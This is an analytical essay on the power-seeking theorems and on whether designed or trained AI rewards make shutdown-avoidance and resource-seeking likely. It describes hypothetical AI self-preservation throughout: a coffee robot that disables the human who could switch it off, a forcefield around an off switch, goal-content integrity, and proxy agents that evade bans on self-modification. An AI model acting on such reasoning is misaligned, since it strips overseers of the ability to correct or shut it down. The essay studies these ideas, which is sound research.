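# Designed rewards, human data and the power-seeking theorems: are AI objectives a random sample?

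## The objection and its background, 2008–2019

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents that choose their actions to score well on some goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in many environments, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which shutdown would close. In these results, "power" means an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from its current state. The results bear on an older worry about power in the everyday sense, that very capable AI systems would try to gain control over resources and people, whatever their makers built them to do.

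The objection is that nobody pulls the goal of an AI system out of a hat. Companies train a system to do something they want done, largely on material that people wrote, and the goals that come out of this process may look nothing like a typical member of the set of all possible goals. As a numbered argument:

1. The theorems concern most reward functions, where a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state of an environment.
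2. Developers do not sample from the set of all reward functions. They choose rewards for a purpose.
3. Training narrows the outcome further. Human text gives a model certain tendencies before any reward applies, human feedback pushes it towards behaviour that people like, and every learning method has an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions among all those that fit the training data.
4. So the fact that a majority of all reward functions favour power does not give the probability that a trained system seeks power.

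The reasoning is familiar from ordinary statistics. Most whole numbers from one to a million have six digits, but that doesn't help anyone guess the age a stranger will write on a form. However, step 4 only blocks an inference, so concluding that trained systems will not seek power requires a further premise about the region where real goals fall.

The main reply is that a narrow region of goals can still favour power-seeking. For instance, if developers mostly reward systems for finishing long and difficult tasks, survival and resources might be useful for the resulting goals more often than for randomly chosen ones.

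### Rewards, policies and learned goals

Many of the systems now in dispute are language models, which developers make in stages, starting with pretraining. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the values slightly to make what the author actually wrote next more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any document in the manner of the people who might have written it.

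Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers and ask people to compare pairs of its answers. They often use the comparisons to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass tests.

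The theorems use a more abstract model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. The reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is an agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model itself.

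A learned goal is what a trained system steers towards in new situations, and it may differ from the reward that trained it. Suppose developers reward a robot for bringing coffee in a building where the coffee is always in the kitchen. The robot may learn to bring coffee, or it may learn to go to the kitchen and carry back whatever is on the counter. Both goals fit the training record. In a later note on his own *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals at all. In his view, a reward signal often works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network. The distinction matters for the numbered argument because step 2 is about rewards and step 3 is about what the system learns, and a developer with complete control of the reward could still fail to get the intended goal.

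### Omohundro and Bostrom on instrumental goals

The worry goes back at least to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. His example was a chess robot. A robot that is off wins no games, so one that plans ahead to win has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even though nobody wrote survival into its goal. He made a similar case for resources in a talk based on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that more space, time, energy and matter help with "almost all goals", and that he did not care what the goal was.

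Omohundro left designers some room by defining drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but he doubted that simple countermeasures would hold. If developers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, he expected it to build a proxy agent to run the modified computation, or to add an interpreted layer on top and make its changes there. Whether this follows depends on what the revulsion covers. A system averse only to editing its source code could still use a proxy, but one averse to self-improvement by any route would have no reason to look for a workaround. So the difficulty seems to lie with designers, who have to write the broader version.

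The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the wording that Turner and colleagues later quoted. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) began with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He then set out the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such goal is self-preservation, provided that the final goal extends some way into the future. Another is what he called goal-content integrity. An agent will do more for its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering it.

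The phrase "wide range of final goals" describes the extent of a set of goals. Such a set can leave out most of what a sensible developer would aim for, and its extent does not tell us how probable any goal in it is. Omohundro's "almost all goals" is a stronger claim about the set, but it gives no probabilities either.

Bostrom listed three ways to predict what an AI system would do. The first is design competence, where we predict that a system will pursue the goal its makers set. The second is inheritance, where a system made from a human template keeps human motivations. The third is instrumental reasons, which he considered useful because they might allow some prediction even if we knew almost nothing about the system's final goals. The objection is, in effect, that we know a good deal more than that about the final goals of AI systems.

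Bostrom attached conditions to the other two methods, however. Prediction from design works only if the makers can build a system that stably pursues the goals they chose, and he thought it would be easier to build one with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. By inheritance he meant chiefly the emulation of a particular brain, and he warned that the process could corrupt the values. Training a language model on human text doesn't copy a brain, so it is at best a looser kind of inheritance, and Bostrom's warning would apply to it at least as strongly.

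### The exchange over "Don't Fear the Terminator"

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their account, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one. On this view, an AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and the AI has a drive for power only if somebody gives it one.

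LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments, which a forum post later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, answered with a toy Markov decision process in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Under the optimal policy, the agent presses the button. Russell stressed that nobody had given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

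Written out, the arithmetic is short. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the agent off before it delivers. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 1 − p. An agent that presses it expects 1, which is larger for every p above zero. (This assumes that pressing the button costs nothing, in time or otherwise.)

LeCun said he understood the point but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them moronic objectives. He wrote that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective, as carmakers include brakes, and keep a mechanism for adding new terms when something unforeseen went wrong. If all that failed, he argued, machines were physically vulnerable, and a specialised defensive AI would beat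 a general one with similar computing resources.

The safeguard term is easy to add to the toy case as a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing then yields 1 − c, so the optimal policy leaves the human alone whenever c is greater than p, the risk of shutdown. If that risk is one per cent, a penalty slightly above a hundredth of the reward for the coffee is enough. Russell was therefore right about the original reward function, and LeCun was right about the one with the penalty.

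The toy case cannot settle whether designers would anticipate every way a robot could avoid being switched off. Zador, who doubted that killing people would often be the best plan, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. That also brings the expected reward back to 1, with no penalty. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective function, and that commercial pressure pushes firms to sell systems before getting them right.

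Zador had a counting argument of his own. He wrote that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a vanishingly small share. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. The weakness in this argument is that an agent that optimises does not draw its plan at random from all the plans that would work. Critics later found the same weakness in the other side's argument, since developers do not draw rewards at random either.

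The most concrete evidence in the thread concerned Facebook, which LeCun offered as an example of correction. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took the same facts as proof of his own point, since capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users. The case partly supports both of them. It shows that deliberately chosen rewards can be bad and that developers can replace them. But the recommendation system had no means of resisting the change. By Bostrom's argument from goal-content integrity, a system that plans ahead would have a reason to resist, so developers would also need to protect the mechanism for updating its objective.

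Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, came close to this when he raised the possibility that systems could foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to judge another's output and thereby trains it. Bengio replied that such learned critics tend to be biased, and that optimising hard against a fixed one does not work. A reward model trained on human comparisons also judges another model's output, so his caution applies to the feedback stage of language-model training.

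LeCun also argued that almost no AI system of the day was autonomous, a defence that did not depend on good objectives. He said developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without reference to the objective. His claim was about the technology of 2019, while Russell was concerned about what would happen as capabilities grew under the same general plan.

LeCun and Russell both assumed that people design objectives rather than draw them at random. LeCun assumed competent designers who watch for bad effects and can always rewrite the objective, which he thought had a "trainable part" through which handlers could teach a machine to behave. Russell assumed designers like those he saw in practice, who write down one fixed objective, leave things out, and give it to a machine that optimises it. His coffee robot has an ordinary, designed goal, so step 2 of the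 objection does not apply to it. Step 2 does count against Russell's broader claim, in a Vanity Fair passage that LeCun pasted into the thread, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. That claim is about goals in general, so it needs some account of which goals are likely.

Turner and colleagues cite the article as part of the discussion that their theorems were meant to clarify. In his review of the debate, Turner granted that LeCun and Zador had raised at least one good point, which he put as a question: "We choose the AI's objective, and so why must that objective incentivize power-seeking?" He complained that nobody in the thread saw what kind of question this was. He thought they should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's objective, and argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a system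 learns to seek it. The answer would then depend on their beliefs about the objective, which is where LeCun and Russell differed.

Turner later tried to state the best case for LeCun's side in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He said general agents might emerge from training on many tasks that they have to complete together, and might learn a strong drive to cooperate. Their goals might stay narrow, so that they respond to their surroundings somewhat as a thermostat does and do not try to optimise the world. This case does not rest on the designer's choice of objective. Turner did not find it very convincing, but he thought it better than the argument from evolution.

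## What the power-seeking theorems average over, 2019–2021

Turner complained that nobody in the Facebook debate had fixed an environment or stated their beliefs about the agent's objective. His own theorems require both. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) took a Markov decision process without rewards, drew a reward for each state from the same distribution, and worked out which actions would most often be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the version he published with four co-authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, no longer needs random rewards. Its results rest on counting the ways to reassign a reward function's values among the states.

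So the phrase "most reward functions" in step 1 of the numbered argument has changed meaning once, and neither meaning is a forecast of the rewards companies will choose.

### Visit distributions and POWER

The environments in the theorems have finitely many states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

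A policy's visit distribution from a given state lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted by a factor of γ per step. If the agent starts in one state, moves to a second, and then stays in a third for good, the entries are 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ), or 1, 0.9 and 8.1 when γ = 0.9. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The visit distributions available from a state therefore represent all the agent's options there, as far as reward is concerned. The theorems leave out options that are never strictly better than the alternatives, such as alternating between two states when the agent could stay in either.

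Write V\*(s, γ) for the largest total that any policy can collect from state s under a reward function R. POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals, averages this quantity over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front rescales the total so that the weights on all future steps add up to one. The result is the best reward per step that the agent could get from the next step onwards, averaged over the goals it might have.

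The main illustration in the 2021 version is a small map. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and it cannot come back from any of these. The shutdown state leads only to itself. Beyond its entrance, the right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay only in the lower one, since the upper one sends it straight back.

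Suppose D gives each state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. At shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, so POWER there is 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right-hand room the agent can choose the better of two states and stay there, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The lower-left state falls in between, at 7/12 for an agent that doesn't discount, because an agent that prefers the upper state can spend only half its time there.

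By the same arithmetic, the starting state has a POWER above 4/5 without discounting, since from there the agent can still reach all four states where it could settle. Every first move lowers the agent's POWER, so "seeking power" here means taking an action that leads to more POWER than some other action does.

POWER also depends on how patient the agent is, which is set by the discount factor γ. In the 2019 version, Turner compared a state that offers an immediate choice between two places to settle with a state that offers three after a one-step wait. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

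POWER also assumes an agent that can find the best policy for whatever goal it has, and the main theorems are about this idealised agent. Turner and colleagues grant that the assumption can give odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they define a second version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which averages over the policies the agent would actually come up with. Their example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. Under the second version, with uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find its way to three of the end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.

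All these figures depend on D, and another choice of D can reverse them. Suppose D puts all its probability on a single reward function, which gives a reward of 1 at shutdown and 0 everywhere else. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the right-hand room has a POWER of 0. A less contrived change to D also has an effect in Turner's 2019 version, where two routes are optimal equally often when rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are more common than low ones, one of those routes is optimal about 54 per cent of the time at γ = 1/2.

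### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The 2021 version avoids this dependence by counting reward functions. Reassigning any reward function's values among the states in every possible way produces a collection of reward functions called its orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, work through an orbit for a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. A ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry, or he survives and ends up with an apple. Death plays the part of shutdown, and only the final outcome matters. With the values 10, 5 and 0 there are six arrangements:

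| Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six arrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In each of the other two, swapping the value of shutdown with that of the cherry or the apple produces an arrangement in which survival is best, and the four results are all different. The sizes of the rewards don't affect this count. Values of 10, 9.99 and 0 would also give four to two, although an agent with those values would lose only 0.01 by settling for second best.

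The general definition compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂, such as the POWER of two states or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Turner and colleagues consider distributions over reward functions. A distribution also has an orbit, made up of the distributions produced by reassigning which states receive which rewards. They say that f₁ is at least f₂ "for most" if, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. They compare this to a vote that the larger set of options cannot lose.

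The guarantee comes from a symmetry in the environment. The larger set of options has to contain a copy of the smaller one, which means that swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. On the map, swapping shutdown with the lower-right state turns "stay shut down for ever" into "stay in the lower-right state for ever". The same swap turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours the right-hand room. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the functions that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour the room. The room also has an option left over after the matching, so the two numbers cannot always be equal.

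With discounting, the match has to be exact at every step, and Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have symmetries of this kind. Their more widely applicable results are about agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only where the agent ends up matters. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of end states. They therefore tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay. Shutdown is such a state, and an agent that enters it cannot leave, so most reward functions make it optimal never to enter.

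In these results, "most" guarantees only half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues wondered in their discussion whether an environment with a million suitable symmetries would produce a stronger tendency than an environment with one. In his 2021 post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner answered that if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. He reasoned that the real world offers trillions of things to do while alive and not much otherwise, so nearly every member of every orbit would make survival optimal. Turner and Tadepalli then proved a general result of this form, in which the members that favour the larger set are at least n times as numerous as those that favour the smaller. The 2021 definition is the case n = 1, and in the Pac-Man table n is 2.

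However, n depends partly on how we describe the world. If we split the cherry outcome in two, according to whether Pac-Man arrived from the left or the right, n rises from 2 to 3 although the game hasn't changed. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the argument seemed to assume about the same level of detail throughout the model, since otherwise a part described finely would outweigh a part described roughly. Turner agreed, and said this was why he had called his remarks on the matter only the start of a theory.

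Turner and colleagues add that their key results hold for individual reward functions as well as for distributions. A known reward function is a distribution with all its probability in one place, and it has an orbit like any other. For example, the orbit of the reward function that assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state contains one reward function for each state on the map, with the 1 assigned to that state instead. Only the original gives shutdown more POWER than the lower-right state. Two others, which assign 1 to the states where the agent can settle on the right, give the lower-right state more. The rest give both states zero. Leaving out these ties, the orbit favors the lower-right state two to one, as the theorem requires. An agent with the original reward function still shuts down at once, as anyone who knows that function can calculate. The results therefore apply to a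 known reward function in the sense that they are true of its variants.

### Counts, averages and probabilities

A count within each orbit, an average over a random distribution, and a probability about a real system are easy to confuse. The count requires no probabilities. For any reward function, at least as many of the variants in its orbit favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller.

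An action can lead to a state with greater POWER and still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions, because POWER averages how good the best reachable outcomes are rather than counting how often the action is best. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent at a fork can go north, to a state from which it can reach three end states, or northeast, which leads more directly to two of the same three. With uniform rewards and almost no discounting, north has the greater POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But north is optimal only when the extra end state is the best of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. For the other two thirds of reward functions, it is a detour. The theorems about optimal actions therefore include conditions on the environment that exclude such detours. Turner and colleagues think that forks whose branches lead to entirely separate outcomes are reasonably common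 wherever actions are irreversible.

A count over the orbit yields a probability only if D treats all states alike, as it does when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Reassigning rewards among the states then leaves D unchanged, so its orbit contains only D, and the theorems compare the actual probabilities, under D, that each action is optimal. The 2019 version used this set-up, but nobody chooses an AI system's goals by drawing them from such a distribution.

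Estimating the probability that a real system will seek power also requires a distribution over the rewards that developers write or the goals that training produces, and some reason to think that the system acts optimally for them. Turner and colleagues saw that the distribution was missing. In a footnote on the voting analogy, they observe that counting gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although some may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. When a reader of the 2021 post seemed to press the point, Turner replied that he was not trying to make claims about which variants people would actually specify. Thorstad (2024) later named this gap "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

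What is optimal for most reward functions can differ widely from what is optimal for the one a developer chooses, as one of the paper's own illustrations shows. The result about resting places applies to a robot idling in the middle of a room as well as to one that has shut down. For most reward functions, it is optimal to end up somewhere other than that spot. If a developer wants a robot to wait at its charging dock, and it could stop in a thousand places that each have a different reward, then 999 out of every thousand ways of assigning those rewards to the places make it optimal to stop somewhere else. But the developer rewards the robot for being at the dock, so an optimal robot parks there.

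In Pac-Man, by contrast, the designed reward matches the majority. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, and they remark that most of these look nothing like the game's usual score. The usual score also makes survival optimal, but specifically because Pac-Man has to be alive to eat. One therefore has to examine a designed reward itself to learn whether it matches the majority.

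### The limits that the authors state

In the discussion section of the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where the conditions of the theorems hold. They add that we do have prior information, because "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", which is step 2 of the objection. They then briefly give the reply that it may still be hard to specify a variant that does not favour power-seeking of a bad kind. The theorems don't establish this conjecture about what developers can manage.

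The results also cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the full state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the state, and that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform every human. They still expect the key conclusions to hold, because researchers keep pushing learned policies towards optimality. Environments with irregular randomness can also lack the exact copies that the proofs need, but Turner and colleagues hope later work will cover environments that are almost symmetrical.

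POWER is different from power over people, who do not appear on the map. From the results on shutdown, Turner and colleagues infer that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment, but say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. An agent can have many options because it controls its neighbours or because they are willing to trade with it, and the formula for POWER does not distinguish the two cases.

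Turner and colleagues are more confident in the abstract than in the discussion. In the abstract, they state their result for "most reward functions" without explaining how they count. The claim is correct if "most" refers to the orbit count, but reading it as a statement of likelihood adds the assumption that every variant is equally likely.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake* calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons were that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. Both objections apply regardless of how developers select rewards.

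### How much selection defeats a majority

The objection and the reply both concern unequal weights within an orbit, which raises the question of how unequal those weights must be to outweigh the majority. Suppose that, ignoring ties, the members of an orbit that favour power outnumber the others by at least n to 1, and that no member is more than k times as likely as any other to be the reward a developer ends up with. Then k measures how strongly the whole process, including deliberate choices and mistakes, selects among the variants.

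Let m be the probability of the least likely member, and let b be the number of members that do not favour power. There are at least n × b members that favour power, each with a probability of at least m, so together they have at least nbm. The other b members each have at most km, so together they have at most kbm. The chance of getting a reward function that favours power is therefore at least

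nbm / (nbm + kbm) = n/(n + k).

The weights could equally lean the other way. If the majority is exactly n to 1, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of nk/(nk + 1). For a majority of a thousand to one, the range is as follows:

| Selection, k | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9999999% |

Without selection, the majority determines the outcome. When k equals n, the guaranteed probability is only one half, and when k is a million the guarantee is practically worthless. If developers would never write some variants, k has no upper limit and the lower bound is zero.

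A factor of a thousand takes little selection to offset. In an environment with 1,001 end states, one of which is shutdown, and a different reward for each, the majority against shutdown is a thousand to one. Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to offset it, since they can distinguish 1,024 cases. Specifying the full ordering of the end states takes about 8,500 decisions, so a developer with complete control of the reward would have far more selection available than it needs to offset the majority. Larger environments make little difference, because the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of end states, reaching about forty for Turner's trillions of options.

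The bound can also be applied to developers' mistakes, where the reply is most likely to succeed. If a developer aims for a safe reward function but ends up with an even reshuffle of its values, k is close to 1 and the count is a good guide to what happens next. Actual mistakes seem different. When Facebook rewarded clicks, it substituted something it could measure for something it wanted, and most of the values stayed roughly where the designers would have put them. Whether mistakes of this kind favour power-seeking depends on the particular mistakes.

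One also cannot assume that deliberate selection reduces power-seeking. In the Pac-Man table, the two arrangements that favour shutdown describe a machine whose best move is to turn itself off immediately. Nobody would sell such a machine, so developers who want a useful product would rule out exactly the arrangements that the theorems count as not seeking power. Selection then raises the chance of power-seeking above the majority's share of the arrangements, towards the right-hand column of the second table. In that case, it favours only the limited power that a working dishwasher has by being switched on. A developer may also want the machine to stop when told to, which requires the reward to distinguish a shutdown that a person ordered from one that nobody ordered, a distinction missing from the three-outcome example.

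A more basic problem is that an orbit can include reward functions developers could not choose, because a reward built from a few measurable features cannot take on every arrangement of values. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by counting only the members of an orbit that belong to a restricted set. Their theorem then requires each of the n swaps to turn a reward function in that set into another one in the set. If a swap turns a sensible reward into one that nobody could write, it no longer adds to the majority, and n has to be recalculated.

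## Rewards a developer would actually write, 2022

Turner and Tadepalli's restricted count does not settle which reward functions belong in the restricted set. Turner addressed this question in a 2022 post on realistic objectives and raised a version of step 2 against his own theorems. He wrote that his earlier argument assumes the set of objectives people might specify is closed under permutation, so reassigning the values of a plausible reward function always yields another plausible one. He called this unrealistic because developers reward agents for features they can observe. For example, Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a robot hand gets them for solving a Rubik's cube.

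Reshuffling Pac-Man's reward values over every possible screen of the game could give ten points to one arrangement of dots and none to an almost identical one, with no rule connecting the two. A developer could specify such a reward only by listing the value of each screen, and Turner considered it practically impossible to choose rewards that freely in an environment with a trillion states.

A more realistic reward function first reduces each state to a few features. In the simplest case, it then takes a weighted sum of them:

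R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + αₖfₖ(s)

In Pac-Man, f₁(s) might be the number of dots eaten and α₁ the points for each dot. The developer chooses only the k weights, however many states there are. The variants to count are then the ways of reassigning those weights among the features, so the result depends on which features the reward uses.

### Shapes, coordinates and survival

Turner's main example is a map of six squares. The agent starts in the middle. A blank square to the left leads to a triangle, and a blank square to the right leads to a circle and a star. The agent can stay on any square and maximises its average reward per step, so only the square where it settles matters.

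Leaving aside the option of never moving, the agent has two places to settle on the left and three on the right. The right side therefore contains one whole copy of the left side, with a square to spare. Since the theorems count only whole copies, they guarantee that going right is optimal for at least 1/2 of the variants of any reward function. (If the five values all differ, the true share is 3/5, because the highest value falls on each square equally often. Turner conjectured that a sharper theorem would guarantee this.)

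Suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight each for the triangle, the circle and the star. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. The agent goes left in the two where the triangle gets the 3, and right in the other four. The guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the developer has fewer rewards to choose from. It rises because the reward ignores the blank squares, which had made the left side look larger. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, and both directions are optimal because each side has one.

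The count carries over to the weights because the features match the symmetry of the map. Swapping the triangle's square with the circle's and then reading off the shapes gives the same result as reading off the shapes and then swapping "triangle" with "circle". Other features lack this property. In another of Turner's maps, the agent starts at (0, 0) and the reward is α₁x + α₂y, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1).

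Each side has two squares, but the only possible reshuffle swaps α₁ and α₂, which never turns the left-hand options into the right-hand ones. If both weights are −1, the best square on the left gives a reward of 2 and the best on the right gives −1. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours going left. If both weights are positive, the whole orbit favours going right. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing here, and the signs the developer picks determine which way the agent goes.

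Features can also weaken a majority that raw rewards would guarantee. In Turner's example, one feature represents being dead and another represents being alive. Counting raw reward functions might give a majority of a thousand to one or more for survival, because there are many more ways to be alive. With only two feature weights, say 5 for life and 2 for death, the only other variant swaps them and favours death, so the ratio falls to 1:1.

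*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a similar difficulty from the other direction, by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions over states favour entering it. A natural response is that an agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this response, but anyone who gives it has stopped treating the number of states as a guide to what the agent will do. If a reward's features do not distinguish between the states of Dreamland, or between the trillions of ways to be alive, the reward gives no weight to how many there are.

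Allowing rewards to depend on more of what happens can eliminate the majority that favours survival. Turner considered objectives that depend on an agent's complete history of actions and observations. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and going up keeps the agent alive while going down kills it. Formally, the agent keeps choosing actions after it dies, although they have no effect, so exactly as many histories begin with down as with up. As many objectives therefore favour death as favour survival. If objectives can depend only on observations, all the histories after death look the same, and most objectives favour survival again.

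Adding a term for an agent's actions wouldn't necessarily make the agent safe, since the new objective might still mostly reward resources. Life and death balance only across the whole set of objectives, most of which nobody would write.

### Which sets of objectives keep the majority

Turner's post states the general form of the condition behind Turner and Tadepalli's restricted count, which covers all these cases. Let D be the set of plausible objectives, and let B be a set of outcomes that contains n copies of a smaller set A. The majority for B still holds within D if, for every objective in D that favours A, swapping A with any of the copies gives another objective in D.

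The condition doesn't restrict objectives that already favour B. Adding more of them to D can only make the condition easier to meet, because they may be the swapped versions it requires. Adding an objective that favours A makes it harder to meet, because each of that objective's n swapped versions must then be plausible too. If no plausible objective favours A, the condition holds automatically and the majority for B is unanimous.

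Turner expected the condition to hold in practice because our methods for specifying objectives are "quite expressive", so the results would apply in the appropriate situations. But expressiveness shows only that developers could specify an objective, not that they would. With a reward model trained on human comparisons, for example, a developer could in principle reward almost any behaviour that people can recognise, including the opposite of what its product is meant to do. If "plausible" covers everything developers could write, D is large and closure is easier to satisfy, but the count has little bearing on what they will do. Restricting it to what they would write makes the count more relevant but closure much harder to defend.

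### Rewards for resources in two video games

Turner then applied his approach to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. He imagined training an agent with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game, varying the weights while keeping the opponent and training method fixed. In his Minecraft example, the agent earns α₁ for each unit of iron ore and α₂ for each unit of coal it has in chests within 100 blocks of its starting point after two in-game days. He reasoned through both examples without training any agents.

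| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Training changes nothing, and the untrained network soon loses | Training changes nothing, and the agent tends not to gain power |
| All negative | The agent learns to throw away its resources, then has no preference between winning and losing | The agent doesn't hoard ore, and the reward teaches it little else |
| At least one positive | The agent gathers as much of that resource as it can | If training works well enough, the agent tends to stay alive |

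"Power" here means control over resources inside the game. A reader objected to the second row, arguing that an agent with a large starting stock might have to build up its infrastructure to spend everything in time, or cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but replied that StarCraft players start with little, so an agent can get rid of its resources without doing either. The signs of the weights are therefore informative only alongside the details of the environment.

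Reassigning weights never changes how many are negative, so an all-negative reward has no variants that favour hoarding. The condition therefore fails if developers might plausibly write such a reward. If they would write only rewards with at least one positive weight, it holds trivially, because no reward in D favours throwing the resources away.

The two-resource case shows that a small set of carefully chosen rewards can favour hoarding resources more uniformly than a random set does. If coin tosses set the signs of the two weights, both would be negative a quarter of the time, and hoarding would raise the reward the other three quarters of the time. A developer who wants iron or coal gives at least one of them a positive weight, so hoarding always raises the reward.

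However, this result is unsurprising because Turner used features that are themselves resources, and an agent that gets points for iron will collect iron. The reply to the objection works in general only if resources are also useful under rewards that don't include them.

### Retargetability

The StarCraft analysis is about what training produces and does not assume that the trained agent plays optimally. Turner and Tadepalli based their theory on this approach. They treat a way of making decisions as a function that takes a setting θ and returns the probability of each outcome. The setting could be a utility function that an agent maximises, or the reward weights that a developer gives to a training algorithm.

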